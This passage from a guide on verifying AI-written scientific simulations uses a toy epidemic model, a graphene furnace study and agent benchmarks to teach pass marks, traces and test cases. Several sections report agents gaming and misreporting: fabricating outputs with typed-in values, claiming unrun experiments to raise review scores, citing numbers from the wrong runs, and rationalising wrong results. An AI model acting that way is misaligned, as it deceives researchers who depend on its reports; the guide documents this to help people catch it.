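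Two of these entries address the faulty programs from the previous section. The leaking program breaks the rule about start-of-day counts, and the slow program has the wrong daily rates. A specification does not stop an assistant from making either mistake, but it makes clear that they are mistakes.

The assistant can help improve the specification. *Adding New Capability in Existing Scientific Application with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that asking for code right away had very limited success, and that it was easier for people and models to reach a common understanding by revising a specification than by revising code. *False Summit and Silent Drift*, the graphene study, recommends writing the specification without any AI involvement. A researcher can combine the two approaches by filling in all nine parts first and then asking the assistant what is unclear. If the assistant writes the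 first draft, its unstated assumptions may look like the researcher's decisions.

Yi Zhou (2026), in *From Paper to Program*, tested how much a specification helps language models program algorithms from quantum physics. Without one, models working from a review article of about 100 pages wrote a correct program in 6 of 13 attempts. When the same model or another one first wrote a specification from the article, all 16 combinations of specification writer and programmer succeeded. GPT 5.4 failed all three times without a specification and succeeded all four times with one. It also succeeded in both attempts with a version of the specification in ordinary English prose, so a researcher does not need formal notation to benefit.

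The attempts without a specification generally ended after about 20 rounds of human feedback, while those with one had no fixed limit. That limit does not explain the difference in results, because no successful combination needed more than 13 rounds. On a harder algorithm, 4 of 11 attempts succeeded with a specification and none of 11 without, but the attempts without one also had to meet some stricter criteria. The study supports writing a specification, but the ones it used were far more detailed than a single page, so it does not show how short a specification can be.

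Zhou passed error messages and results that made no physical sense to the agents, and left them to find and fix the bugs in the source code. Some of the failed programs were supposed to construct a quantum state and calculate its energy, but instead reported the exact energy from a separate calculation, a fault that is hard to see from the result. An epidemic program could do the same by solving z = 1 − exp(−2z) and printing 79.7% without simulating anything. A specification should therefore state how the program must obtain each output. The prompt should also leave out hand-calculated answers where possible.

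### A few values by hand

The next step is to work out what a correct program should output. Calculating one day of the epidemic takes a minute with a calculator. There are 0.5 × 1 × 0.999 = 0.4995 new infections and 0.25 recoveries, so day 1 should begin with S = 998.5005, I = 1.2495 and R = 0.25.

It helps to include a value that depends on time, since the final share and the peak height do not. At the start, each infected person adds about 0.5 infections a day and recovers at a rate of 0.25 a day, so the number of infected grows by about 25% daily. After ten days it should be about 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3. The true figure is slightly lower, about 9.1, because a few people are no longer susceptible. The slow program grows by only 12.5% a day and reaches about 3.2.

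### A pass mark for each stage

To use hand-calculated values as a pass/fail test, the researcher has to set a tolerance for how far the output may differ from them. Under the specification template in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026), a specification is invalid unless its tolerance section contains at least one number.

The tolerance must be wide enough for a correct program to pass. Some values, such as the counts after one day, should match to several decimal places, but a program with one-day steps can only approximate others, such as the final share of 79.7%. For that share, a range of 77–83% is reasonable. It catches a badly mistyped rate, but all three programs pass, so other marks are needed to detect smaller differences.

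Those marks are easier to set if the assistant adds one rule at a time. The epidemic can be built in three stages:

| Stage | Starting values | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery only | S = 900, I = 100, R = 0 | I = 75 after one day and 56.25 after two |
| Infection only | S = 500, I = 500, R = 0 | S = 375 and I = 625 after one day |
| Both | S = 999, I = 1, R = 0 | Hand-calculated counts on day 1, about 9 infected on day 10, total always 1,000, final share 77–83% |

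The slow program fails the recovery stage, with 87.5 infected after one day instead of 75. The leaking program fails the infection stage. It correctly reduces S to 375 but then calculates infections from that figure, so I rises only to 593.75 and about 31 people disappear in one day. In the full epidemic, the same faults changed the final share by no more than a few percentage points.

The assistant should not go on to the next stage until the program has passed the checks for the current one. Zhou calls this rule a stop gate. In the quantum project, the energy a program computed did not count as evidence until the program had passed an earlier mathematical check, because an accurate energy from a faulty state could be a coincidence. It also helps to repeat the old checks after each addition, since new code can break what worked before.

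### A newcomer builds a graphene simulation

The graphene project is the closest documented case of a newcomer working in this way. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He describe a researcher who built the simulation in April and May 2026 with GPT-5.4 (later 5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher had a background in electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had never taken a course in fluid mechanics or heat transfer, used MOOSE, or modelled this process.

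Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow at low pressure through a furnace tube 60 centimetres long. At 1,273 kelvin (1,000 °C), the methane leaves carbon on a copper foil, which forms graphene, a layer one atom thick. Hydrogen etches some of this layer away. The simulation has to combine heat, gas flow, the movement of methane and the reactions on the copper.

Chiang and He divided the work into six stages and set a pass mark for each stage before it began. The researcher checked the results against hand calculations, known limits, conservation balances and published values, and did not accept the assistant's explanations as evidence.

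| Stage | What it adds | Sample pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane, without reactions | No loss of methane anywhere |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in the hot zone as its density falls |
| 5 | Methane carried by expanding gas | Mass error below 1%, and no methane loss without reactions |
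| 6 | Graphene growth and etching | Coverage between 0 and 1, and methane balance within 0.3% |

The study compared three ways of prompting. With direct prompting, the researcher asked for the complete simulation at once. With staged prompting, they asked for one stage at a time and supplied the geometry and operating conditions. In the third condition, they also gave the assistant four instructions drawn from published research, such as the correct form of the methane transport equation.

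Direct prompting never produced a simulation that converged, meaning one in which the solver settled on a solution. Staged prompting worked with both assistants, and the instructions from the literature made it much quicker:

| Prompts needed | GPT | GPT with literature | Claude | Claude with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

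Most of the saving was in Stage 6, where the assistants had spent many prompts repairing unsuitable equations. The wording of the instructions also mattered. The literature summary mentioned that hydrogen etches graphene, but the researcher had not made this a requirement, and Claude's first version left it out. Chiang and He advise stating each such fact as a requirement, for example that the growth formula "must include" a certain factor.

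The prompt counts probably overstate the value of the literature, because one researcher did all four builds and may have learned from the earlier ones. Chiang and He write that the four instructions prevented every geometry error, missing term and wrong equation form in the stages where they applied. But their own list of failures includes all three kinds in the builds with literature, such as a diffusion term without the gas density and the missing etching.

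### False summits and silent drift

Chiang and He call a simulation a false summit if it converges and looks physically plausible but contains incorrect physics. They call it silent drift when an unchecked number or geometric assumption enters at one stage and passes unnoticed through later ones.

In one clear case of a plausible but wrong result, methane was lost for reasons that had nothing to do with chemistry. The amount of methane that the gas carries through a given area depends on ρuY, where ρ (rho) is the gas's density, u its velocity and Y methane's share of its mass. Without the literature, both assistants initially used uY, which leaves out the density. The error would matter little if the density were constant, but the gas in the furnace expands about fourfold as it heats up.

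The effect is easiest to see with no reactions, when Y should be the same everywhere. The symbol ∇· stands for the net flow out of a point. In a steady flow, as much gas enters any small region as leaves it, so ∇·(ρu) is zero and the correct transport term is too:

∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0

The incorrect term becomes Y ∇·u, which is not zero where the gas expands and speeds up. The simulation therefore adds or removes methane for no physical reason, and the result could be mistaken for real chemistry. In one version, methane dipped slightly around the copper, where growing graphene would consume it. In another, an attempt to suppress the error had left diffusion dominant, and methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value.

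The zero-reaction test exposes the error. The researcher switches off all surface reactions and reruns the simulation. Nothing can now consume methane, so any remaining loss must come from the program. Chiang and He reject a simulation if methane differs by more than 0.01% between inlet and outlet. Checking the whole tube, as their Stage 2 criterion requires, is safer because a dip in the middle could leave the two ends equal. The test also needs repeating once gas flow is added, because a program can pass at Stage 2, before there is any flow, and still have the wrong transport term later.

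The main example of silent drift is the inlet speed from the previous section, which GPT set at 14.6 instead of 3.45 metres per second in Stage 3. The speed is too high by a factor of about 4.2, which is also the ratio of the furnace temperature (1,273 kelvin) to the temperature of the incoming gas (300 kelvin), so GPT may have calculated the speed for gas already at furnace temperature. The pass mark could not reveal the error because it tested the ratio of the centre speed to the inlet speed, which stays correct if both are too high by the same factor. The stage also needed a pass mark for the inlet speed itself.

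The Stage 3 pass mark is also wrong for the final simulations. It is a ratio of two, which is correct for smooth flow in a round tube, but those simulations used a flat two-dimensional slice, for which the ratio is 1.5. A correct program would therefore fail. Researchers should check where a pass mark comes from before they conclude that the program is wrong.

The most troubling false summit concerned the speed of graphene growth. Working with the literature instructions, Claude went through three versions of the surface reactions. The first left out etching and the factor that slows growth as the copper surface fills up. The second had a reaction boundary with no effect, a fixed methane value instead of the local one, and a unit error. The third had the inverted density formula and grew its film about 200 times too fast.

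Each time, Claude explained the behaviour with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which material arrives, and argued that a low value was normal for this process. When the researcher questioned the fast growth, Claude repeated the argument in more detail, then reworded it and reached the same conclusion. A person found the faults only by going through the equations and the implementation. GPT had used the same argument to explain a simulation in which almost no graphene grew, also because of a faulty density formula. Since the argument was used to explain both almost no growth and growth 200 times too fast, it is not evidence that either result was correct.

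None of the pass marks for Stage 6 concerned time, so they did not catch the fast growth. Chiang and He later proposed one based on a rough time for the surface to fill, which is the number of sites for carbon on the copper divided by the rate at which carbon arrives. With the values from the GPT version, this is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol per square metre divided by 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ mol per square metre per second, or nearly 15 minutes. For the Claude version, the study's estimate is on the order of 100 seconds. These estimates differ a lot, but the simulated film was almost complete after half a second, so a check that allowed a tenfold error would still have caught the problem. Nobody has yet tested whether a newcomer would think of such a mark before knowing about the error.

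The study covers one application and one researcher, who both ran the simulations and classified the failures. GPT changed version partway through Stage 6 of the build without literature, which may have affected the prompt count. The project also drew on some expertise, because the reactor and its operating conditions came from the team's own earlier experiments. Chiang and He did not calibrate the reaction rates against measured growth, so even the corrected simulations cannot predict how fast graphene would grow in that reactor.

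## Printing intermediate states and reading them

A researcher can't check an epidemic simulation against pass marks for day 1 or day 10 if the program prints only the share infected at the end. A researcher who doesn't read code can ask the assistant to print the values at each step, which usually takes only a line or two of extra code.

Agents rarely check intermediate values on their own. *PRBench* examined the records of agents reproducing physics papers and found almost no attempts to compare intermediate values with known limits, or to test part of a program on a case simple enough to solve by hand. The agents also seldom traced a strange result back to its cause.

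### What to ask for

Six items cover most simulations:

| Ask for | In the epidemic | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The first few steps in full | S, I and R for days 0 to 3, with every digit | A wrong rule, or steps in the wrong order |
| Conserved totals at every step | S + I + R − 1,000 | People who vanish or appear |
| Smallest and largest values | The lowest and highest S, I and R so far | Negative counts, runaway growth |
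| The history of one individual or cell | One person's dates of infection and recovery, if the model has individuals | Events in an impossible order |
| The inputs as the program read them | Both rates, the step length and the starting counts | Typing errors, wrong units, ignored settings |
| The random seed | None, because chance plays no part in this model | Results that nobody can repeat |

Checking the smallest value can reveal a fault that checking a conserved total does not. Suppose the assistant runs the epidemic program for six months with weekly instead of daily steps. The total stays at 1,000 and the program prints about 95.5%, which a newcomer might well believe, but in week 8 the number of infected people is −68. Each weekly step subtracts 1.75 times the current number of infected people from that number, and once few susceptible people are left, new infections no longer make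 up the difference.

The largest value is just as easy to check. In a PRBench task on shaping very short laser pulses, an agent left out a reordering step, and the pulse moved outside the time window that the program saved, so every intensity in the output was practically zero.

Totals can look right while the parts are wrong. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced the required equations with a simpler version. The binding energies and sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, but the energies of single particles inside them were off by 6–14 MeV, and the task allowed an error of only 0.5 MeV. If an epidemic program simulates each person separately, the equivalent check is to print everything that happens to one person, such as the day they caught the disease, who infected them and the day they recovered. Nobody should catch the disease twice or from somebody who has already recovered.

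The program should print its inputs after reading them, since the values it uses may differ from those requested. Some programs ignore settings they do not recognise, so a misspelt "recovery rate" leaves the default in place without warning. rustar-aligner, a program from the biology software consortium scverse, avoids this by stopping at startup if a user sets a parameter it does not support.

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. The same program with the same seed should normally give the same result twice. Without the seed, nobody can reproduce the trace of a random simulation. Giving two different programs the same seed does not make their results match, because they may use the random numbers in a different order.

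The request should also tell the assistant to add printing and change nothing else. If the final number then differs in any digit from the previous run, the assistant has probably altered the calculation as well.

### How many digits and how many rows

On day 1, the leaking program, which updates S too early, gives the correct S and R but I = 1.24925 instead of 1.2495, so its total is 999.99975. Printed to two decimals, this row is identical to the correct program's, and the total still prints as 1,000.00 until day 6. If the total is rounded to whole people, it prints as 1,000 until day 17.

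The program should therefore save every digit in a file and round only for display. Python normally keeps about 16 significant digits, so its rounding might put a correct program's total off by about a ten-trillionth of a person. The leak on day 1 is more than a billion times larger. Comparing 16-digit numbers by eye is tedious, so the program should print the difference from 1,000 in a separate column. Adding up rounded columns by hand can cause false alarms, because the sum of three numbers rounded to two decimals can differ from the true total by up to 0.015.

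The epidemic is over in about a hundred days, so the researcher can print every row. A simulation with a million steps and ten thousand cells needs a selection, such as the first five steps, the last five and every thousandth in between. The program should still check the conserved totals and the smallest and largest values at every step and record the worst values, because a fault may fall between the printed rows. For example, the epidemic simulation with weekly steps gives 152, −68, 41, −24 and 14 infected for weeks 7 to 11, but a table of only the odd-numbered weeks would show a smooth decline from 152 to 41 to 14.

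### Reading the epidemic from the top

Each row depends on the one before, so an error on day 1 affects every later day. The first row that disagrees with an independent calculation is the place to look for the fault, since later disagreements may only result from the first. The table shows selected days from a correct run, with two columns from the leaking program for comparison.

| Day | S | I | R | I, leaking program | Total, leaking program |
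|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1,000.00 |
| 1 | 998.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1,000.00 |
| 2 | 997.88 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 1,000.00 |
| 3 | 997.10 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 1,000.00 |
| 6 | 993.40 | 3.79 | 2.81 | 3.78 | 999.99 |
| 10 | 982.65 | 9.11 | 8.24 | 9.05 | 999.96 |
| 20 | 855.54 | 67.59 | 76.88 | 63.98 | 997.86 |
| 29 | 495.67 | 163.23 | 341.10 | 140.57 | 979.89 |
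| 40 | 238.68 | 67.35 | 693.97 | 64.30 | 964.76 |

A user can first check that the inputs and day 0 match the specification, then compare day 1 with the hand calculation. The slow program, which has both rates halved, fails the day 1 comparison. It gives S = 998.75025, I = 1.12475 and R = 0.125, where R, the number of people who have recovered, is half the correct value.

The next check is the early growth rate. While nearly everyone is susceptible, the number of infected should double about every 3.1 days, and in the table it grows from 1 to 1.95 in three days. In the slow program it takes 5.9 days to double. This check needs few digits and works even on a rough plot.

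The user then reads down the columns, where S should never rise, R should never fall, and the total should stay at 1,000. The leaking program loses 0.00025 people on the first day and 2.7 a day around the peak. By the end it has lost about 36, slightly fewer than the first-order estimate of 40.

Another useful check is when the number of infected peaks, which should be as S falls past 500. In the correct run, S falls from 539 on day 28 to 496 on day 29, the day of the peak.

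The final check is to calculate the share infected from the last row, both as R / 1,000 and as (1,000 − S) / 1,000. Both give 81.2% in the correct run, but in the leaking program the first gives 74.8% and the second 78.4%.

### Following one case through two programs

Software developers use the same technique on programs far too large for a spreadsheet. The field report *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn et al., OpenAI, July 2026) collects eight accounts of researchers using agents on scientific software, mostly in biology.

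| Project | What the agents did | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Moved an immunology model to a newer software library | The same predictions for 315 test combinations, within a small tolerance |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote a program of over 20,000 lines in another language | Comparison with the old program, one piece of genetic data at a time |
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools into one program | The same output as the old tools on real data |
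| HelixForge | Rebuilt a tool that inserts known mutations into real DNA data | Runs of the old and new tools with the same data, mutations and seeds |
| hifiasm | Sped up a program that assembles genomes | The same ordering of DNA fragments on data kept back for testing |
| cyvcf2 | Modernised how developers build and release a data-reading library | Existing tests, plus review by people and other agents |
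| bayesm | Rewrote a statistics package and added new methods | Agreement with the original's average estimates |
| HI.SIM | Sped up a simulator of DNA sequencing by about 31% | Output identical to the last byte |

In seven of the projects, people designed most of the checks and decided whether the results passed. HI.SIM was the exception, because the agent built its own tests after a single prompt. Its task was also among the easiest to check, since any difference in the output meant a mistake.

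The rustar-aligner project is the best example of what a trace adds to a score. The project replaces STAR, a program that takes short pieces of RNA sequence, called reads, and finds where in the genome each one came from. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but it no longer seems to have an active developer, so a team used Claude Code to write a replacement that behaves the same way.

Progress stalled when the two programs agreed on about 90% of reads. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing any one of them lowered the score, and the agent then undid the fix. The team solved this by letting the agent add debugging output to both STAR and the new program and trace individual reads through them. The output showed where the two programs diverged, so the agent could fix the bugs one at a time. The team also told it to accept temporary drops in the score. Agreement eventually reached 99.815% for single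 reads and 99.883% for paired reads on a test set of 10,000 yeast reads.

Some of these bugs were very hard to see in the output. In one, the new program tested whether a value was "greater than or equal to" another where STAR tested for "greater than", which matters only when the two are equal. The agent also kept copying rules from parts of STAR that run only for much longer reads. When it edited those parts to trace a short read, nothing changed, so it had to look elsewhere.

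The 99.815% figure excludes differences that the team considered harmless. scverse's *STAR compatibility* gives the raw agreement on position as 96.5%. Some reads fit several places in the genome equally well, and both programs then pick one at random. Excluding these reads is fair, but anyone judging such a comparison should see both numbers and the exclusion rule. Despite the high agreement, the program had faults that appeared only when the team ran it inside a complete analysis. For example, a quality value was 33 too high for every read, which doubled the reported average.

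A researcher with a new simulation has no old program to trace, but can use the hand calculation instead. For the epidemic, the researcher can apply the three daily rules in a spreadsheet and compare it row by row with the simulation's printed output.

### Intermediate values that explained a failure, and one that misled

Checking intermediate values as well as results helped the bayesm team find a bug in their package, which estimates models of consumer choice by taking thousands of random draws. The agent had added a method that first estimates how widely each parameter varies, so that it can take long steps for some parameters and short steps for others. On one model the method never settled. When the team compared the estimated widths with the true ones, they found that each estimate was 1 divided by the correct value. As a result, the parameter with the widest range barely moved, while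 others jumped from side to side at every draw. The method had passed earlier tests despite the bug because all the parameters in them varied by about the same amount.

Another addition to bayesm produced predictions that correlated at 0.991 with those of the program it imitated, but the averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients behind those predictions were outside the team's tolerance. The agent had used one fixed value for a setting that the original program adjusts separately for each coefficient.

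A failed check can also lead people to damage a correct program. HelixForge inserts mutations into DNA data, and one of its audits tested whether the changed reads were balanced between the two DNA strands. Because of how it sampled reads, the audit reported an imbalance that did not exist. The agents then modified the code that inserted the mutations, which had been correct. When a row of a trace fails, it is worth working out that row by hand before asking for a repair.

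Several teams also asked for programs that stop when something goes wrong. Early versions of HelixForge could not fully handle overlapping mutations and produced plausible but wrong genomes. The team made the program stop with a clear error in such cases. The developer of RustQC had to press the agent to make the program stop in the same way when it met an unsupported feature. That agent usually noticed small numerical differences from the old tools, but would declare them "scientifically valid" and carry on.

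The field report has limits as evidence. The contributors chose to take part, described their own projects after finishing them, and were mostly experts in the software concerned. Li and colleagues did not repeat every test, and OpenAI sells one of the agents involved. The accounts of failure are probably more reliable than the reported speed-ups, because neither OpenAI nor the contributors had much reason to exaggerate the failures. Most of the projects had an existing program to compare with, which makes them easier to check than a new simulation.

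### Did the numbers come from a run?

A trace is only useful if the simulation produced it. PRBench describes how agents come to invent data. An agent writes a plausible simulation, runs into errors or slow calculations, and then fills the output files using simplified formulas, typed-in values or fitted curves. In one condensed matter physics task, the plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and used a decay formula with constants typed into the code, even though the instructions had forbidden typed-in outputs. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

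Experiments have found the same behaviour in other kinds of research. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data in 8 of 10 machine learning projects, and telling it not to fabricate results did not stop it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that revised papers after automated reviews. When a reviewer asked for more thorough experiments, the agent often reported experiments it had not run, and the review score went up. Forbidding this worked only when the agent also had plenty of real results to write about.

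*Code Audit Report* (2025), from the Agents4Science conference, shows what placeholder data can look like in a program. The conference was held online in October 2025 for papers with AI agents as the main authors. Claude Code did the audit, which covers one submission about finding new catalysts.

The submitted paper reported energies from density functional theory, a standard way of calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. In the code, the "formation energy" was −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. The paper also reported that 82% of the candidate materials were stable, meaning their energy was less than 0.05 electronvolts above that of the most stable alternative. The code's screening step used a random number between 0 and 0.2 for this difference, so only about a quarter of the candidates would count as stable. The figures relied on ready-made data files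 that nothing in the code could have produced, and the auditor found no output from finished calculations.

An audit by a language model can be wrong, but this one quotes the lines of code it objects to. The comments beside those lines included "Mock DFT results for demonstration" and "Random offset for demonstration". A researcher with no programming skill can find such lines by searching the program's files for words such as "mock", "placeholder", "demonstration" and "random". Random numbers are normal in a simulation that involves chance, but the assistant should be able to explain each use.

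### Real numbers in the wrong place

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a different error, agents misreporting their own work, is now at least as important. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 computational studies in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

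In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) then traced individual numbers from these papers back to the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 results that the files did not support. Only 6 of these were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations on a quantum computer, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step had taken.

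Looking for a reported number somewhere in the output is therefore a poor test. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated this test, it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. It is better to check which run produced the number and under what label. A missing number does not prove fabrication, because the agent may have calculated it without saving it.

These figures come from a single benchmark, and the pass rates depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in *Into the Unknown*, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge a sample of 30, it passed 12, compared with 6 for the original judge. The change since 2025 may also be partly due to the tasks, because *MLR-Bench* and *Into the Unknown* used different problems and tests. Comparing them therefore cannot show that agents have stopped inventing data. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026)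 still found that one agent, Kimi Code, invented results and had a 77% rate of mismatches between its papers and its files.

Some agents do keep honest records. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and raw model calls from two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and wrote a single script that reproduced every result. Two projects are too few to show how common such records are, but they show that it is reasonable to ask for such a script.

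### Repeating the summary from the raw output

The simulation itself should write its raw output to a file, with one row per step and a clear name for each column. The file should also contain the inputs, the seed, and the date and time of the run. People who build research agents often leave such records out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these agents, found that 83% came with code but only 38% with seeds and traces.

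The researcher can then open the file in a spreadsheet and calculate the summary again without the assistant. For the epidemic, this means the share infected from the last row, by both formulas, and the largest value in the I column. A spreadsheet can also check every step. If row 2 holds day 0, with S in column B, I in column C and R in column D, these three formulas should give zero, apart from tiny rounding errors, in every row that has another day after it:

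- `=B2-0.5*B2*C2/1000-B3`
- `=C2+0.5*B2*C2/1000-0.25*C2-C3`
- `=D2+0.25*C2-D3`

Each of the three formulas applies a daily rule to one row, then subtracts the program's value in the next row from the result. For the leaking program, the first and third formulas give zero throughout, but the second gives 0.00025 on the first day and rises to 2.7 near the peak, which points to the rule for I. For the slow program, all three formulas give nonzero values at once.

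The next test is to copy only the program and its input files to an empty folder, run it there, and compare the new output with the old. A program that only reads results left over from an earlier attempt will stop with an error or produce nothing. The epidemic program should produce the same digits again, as should most random simulations run with the same seed. Programs that split their work among several processors may differ slightly in the last digits.

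Changing an input exposes values typed into the code, which a clean start misses because they are the same every time. Before the run, the user writes down which way the result should move and, if possible, by how much. If the infection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the number infected on day 1 should drop from 1.2495 to 1.1496, the peak should be lower and later, and the final share should fall from about 81% to about 65%. A program with a typed-in answer will print 81% again. The results of the slow and leaking programs would both move in the right direction, so this test shows only that the result depends on the input.

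### When the trace itself is wrong

The assistant also writes the printing code, and a mistake there can hide the fault that the trace should reveal. Suppose the leaking program calculates the R column as 1,000 − S − I instead of printing its own count of recovered people. The R column then includes the lost people, so every row totals exactly 1,000 and both formulas for the final share give 78.4%.

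The third spreadsheet formula still detects this. On day 28 the leaking program has 138.7 infected people. A quarter of them, 34.7, should recover, but the printed R rises by 37.4. A conserved total is good evidence only if the program counts each group separately, so the user should request the stored values and add them in the spreadsheet.

Printed inputs can also mislead. A program may read an infection rate of 0.5 from its settings and print it correctly, while the line that calculates infections uses 0.25. The first two rows of the trace give the rates actually in use. The recovery rate is the rise in R between those rows, divided by I on day 0, which is 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 in a correct run. The infection rate is the fall in S between the same rows, times 1,000, divided by S times I on day 0. In a correct run, this is 0.4995 × 1,000 / (999 × 1) = 0.5. With the faulty line, it is 0.25, even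 though the program prints 0.5.

Assistants also adjust values before printing them. The catalyst program replaced some negative energies with zero, a common way to keep results within a sensible range. In the epidemic with weekly steps, doing the same to the printed column would change −68 infected people to 0 and hide the clearest sign of an error. The printed total for that week would then be 1,068 instead of 1,000, so it helps to read several checks together.

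The trace can also be correct when the program is wrong. An assistant might write separate code that produces a correct table from the daily rules, much as the agent in the condensed matter task drew its figures from a formula, while the final number still comes from the faulty program. Every row would pass the spreadsheet test. But if the last row gives 81.2% and the program prints 78.4%, the two numbers come from different calculations, and the table is no evidence about the program.

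## Test cases with answers known in advance

A spreadsheet can repeat every row of the small epidemic, but most research simulations are too large to check this way. For a larger program, the researcher needs test cases, which are runs where they already know the answer or some property of it. The table lists the main kinds.

| Test | Source of the reference answer | Who can set it up |
|---|---|---|
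| Switching a process off | The remaining rules, worked by hand | Anyone who can state the rules |
| Extreme settings | Common sense or a short sum | Anyone who can state the rules |
| Conserved quantities | The rules of the model | Anyone for people or money, a textbook for energy |
| Symmetry | The layout of the problem | Anyone, with some care |
| Exact solutions | A formula for a special case | Anyone with the right textbook |
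| Refinement | The program's own results with smaller steps | Anyone, but the expected rate comes from a textbook |
| Two related runs | A rule that connects their results | Anyone for simple rules, an expert for subtle ones |
| Manufactured solutions | An answer that the tester makes up | An expert, except for very small models |
| Published benchmarks | A book or benchmark collection | Anyone, once an expert has picked a suitable one |

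Choosing the right tests is harder than running them. Language models can write the code for a conservation check, but *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* relies on an expert to choose checks that suit a given simulation.

### Switching processes off and using extreme settings

If a simulation combines several processes, switching off all but one often leaves a case that a person can solve by hand. The recovery-only and infection-only stages of the epidemic are examples, as is the graphene project's run without reactions. Such a test cannot reveal an error in a process that is switched off. For instance, the leaking program passes the recovery-only test because its fault appears only when people leave S.

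Extreme settings can also simplify a problem. If nobody is infected at the start, nobody should become infected later. If the infection rate is 0.2 a day and the recovery rate is 0.25, each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, so an outbreak starting from one case should fade out after about 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 cases. But because so few people catch the disease, this run barely tests what happens when susceptible people become scarce, and a program that fails to multiply by the susceptible share would still pass.

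For simulations that involve chance, *Responsible modelling* (Lucas, Pollington and colleagues, 2020) recommends settings that make the outcome certain, such as an infection probability of 0 or 1. The paper demonstrates its tests on a seven-line program in which everyone picks up a new infection at each step from a randomly chosen person. Chance should make the three pathogens' shares of infections drift until only one pathogen is left. A plot of one person's infections looked right, but a plot of the shares showed three perfectly flat lines, because the program was drawing people without replacement and each person therefore infected exactly one other.

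Running this program with a single pathogen would not expose the bug, even though the outcome is certain, because everyone has the same pathogen at every step whether or not the drawing is correct. Lucas and colleagues caught the bug by simulating 1,000 people and checking that at least one of them infected two or more others, which is practically certain in a correct program.

### Conserved totals and symmetry

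Checking a conserved total is usually the easiest test, since the program can do it at every step of every run. Andrew Clark's doctoral thesis on testing scientific models accidentally includes an error that this test would catch. In its model of the 1918 influenza epidemic, infectious people either recover or die, but the printed equations for recoveries and deaths are identical, and each includes everyone who leaves the infectious group. If an assistant copied these equations, its program would count those people twice, and the total population would grow from the first step. Clark's own program evidently does not have this error, since its plots show about a hundred times as many recoveries as deaths.

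Checking totals matters even more when software adjusts a model's rates to fit data. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) reports that a fitted model can match the data closely even when it produces a negative number of infected people or a population that changes size. The paper's agent, which builds epidemic simulators, therefore rejects simulators with either fault. But a constant total does not show that people move between groups at the right speed, so the slow program passes this check.

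Symmetry tests check that equivalent parts of a problem give the same results. For example, the researcher could ask for a version of the epidemic with two groups of 500 people who all mix evenly, and start each group with half an infected person. The two groups should have identical counts every day, and their combined counts should match the original run. If the groups differ, the program is treating one differently, but even if they agree, it may still be making the same mistake in both.

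Ocean models often have no reference answers, but scientists know the symmetries of the physical system. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) proposes testing the models against those symmetries. However, some symmetrical problems have asymmetrical solutions. For example, a straight column under a heavy enough load buckles to one side, so a perfectly symmetrical result would be wrong.

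### Exact solutions

Equations that have no general solution often have one in a special case. If nobody recovers, the continuous version of the epidemic follows a formula found in many textbooks:

I(t) = N / (1 + (N / I(0) − 1) · exp(−βt))

With recovery switched off, half the population is infected when 999 · exp(−0.5t) = 1, which is after 13.8 days. The correct program takes 16.4 days with one-day steps and 15.2 days with half-day steps, because these steps are too long for a close match. The slow program takes about 30 days.

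Engineers have many tests like this. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written engineering code, lists several. One is the patch test, in which a load should stretch a small block evenly, so every cell should show the same stress.

Exact solutions mostly exist for simple shapes, materials and physics, so tests against them may not run all of the code. For example, the term that describes how a fluid carries its own momentum is zero in steady flow along a straight pipe, so a program that has this term wrong will still calculate the flow correctly.

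The formula must also rest on the same assumptions as the program. *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) gives the example of a classic solution for air flowing over a flat plate, which relies on a simplified theory of the layer of air next to the surface. If a program that solves the full flow equations gives a slightly different result, nobody can tell whether the simplification or a bug caused the difference.

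### Refinement tests

A refinement test repeats a run with smaller steps. The results should settle at a known rate that depends on the numerical method. The epidemic program uses a first-order method, so halving the step should roughly halve the error. The table gives the share infected, counted as everyone who is no longer susceptible. The last column is for a program that mistakenly multiplies only infections, not recoveries, by the step length.

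| Step | Correct | Leaking | Slow | Step length missing from recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
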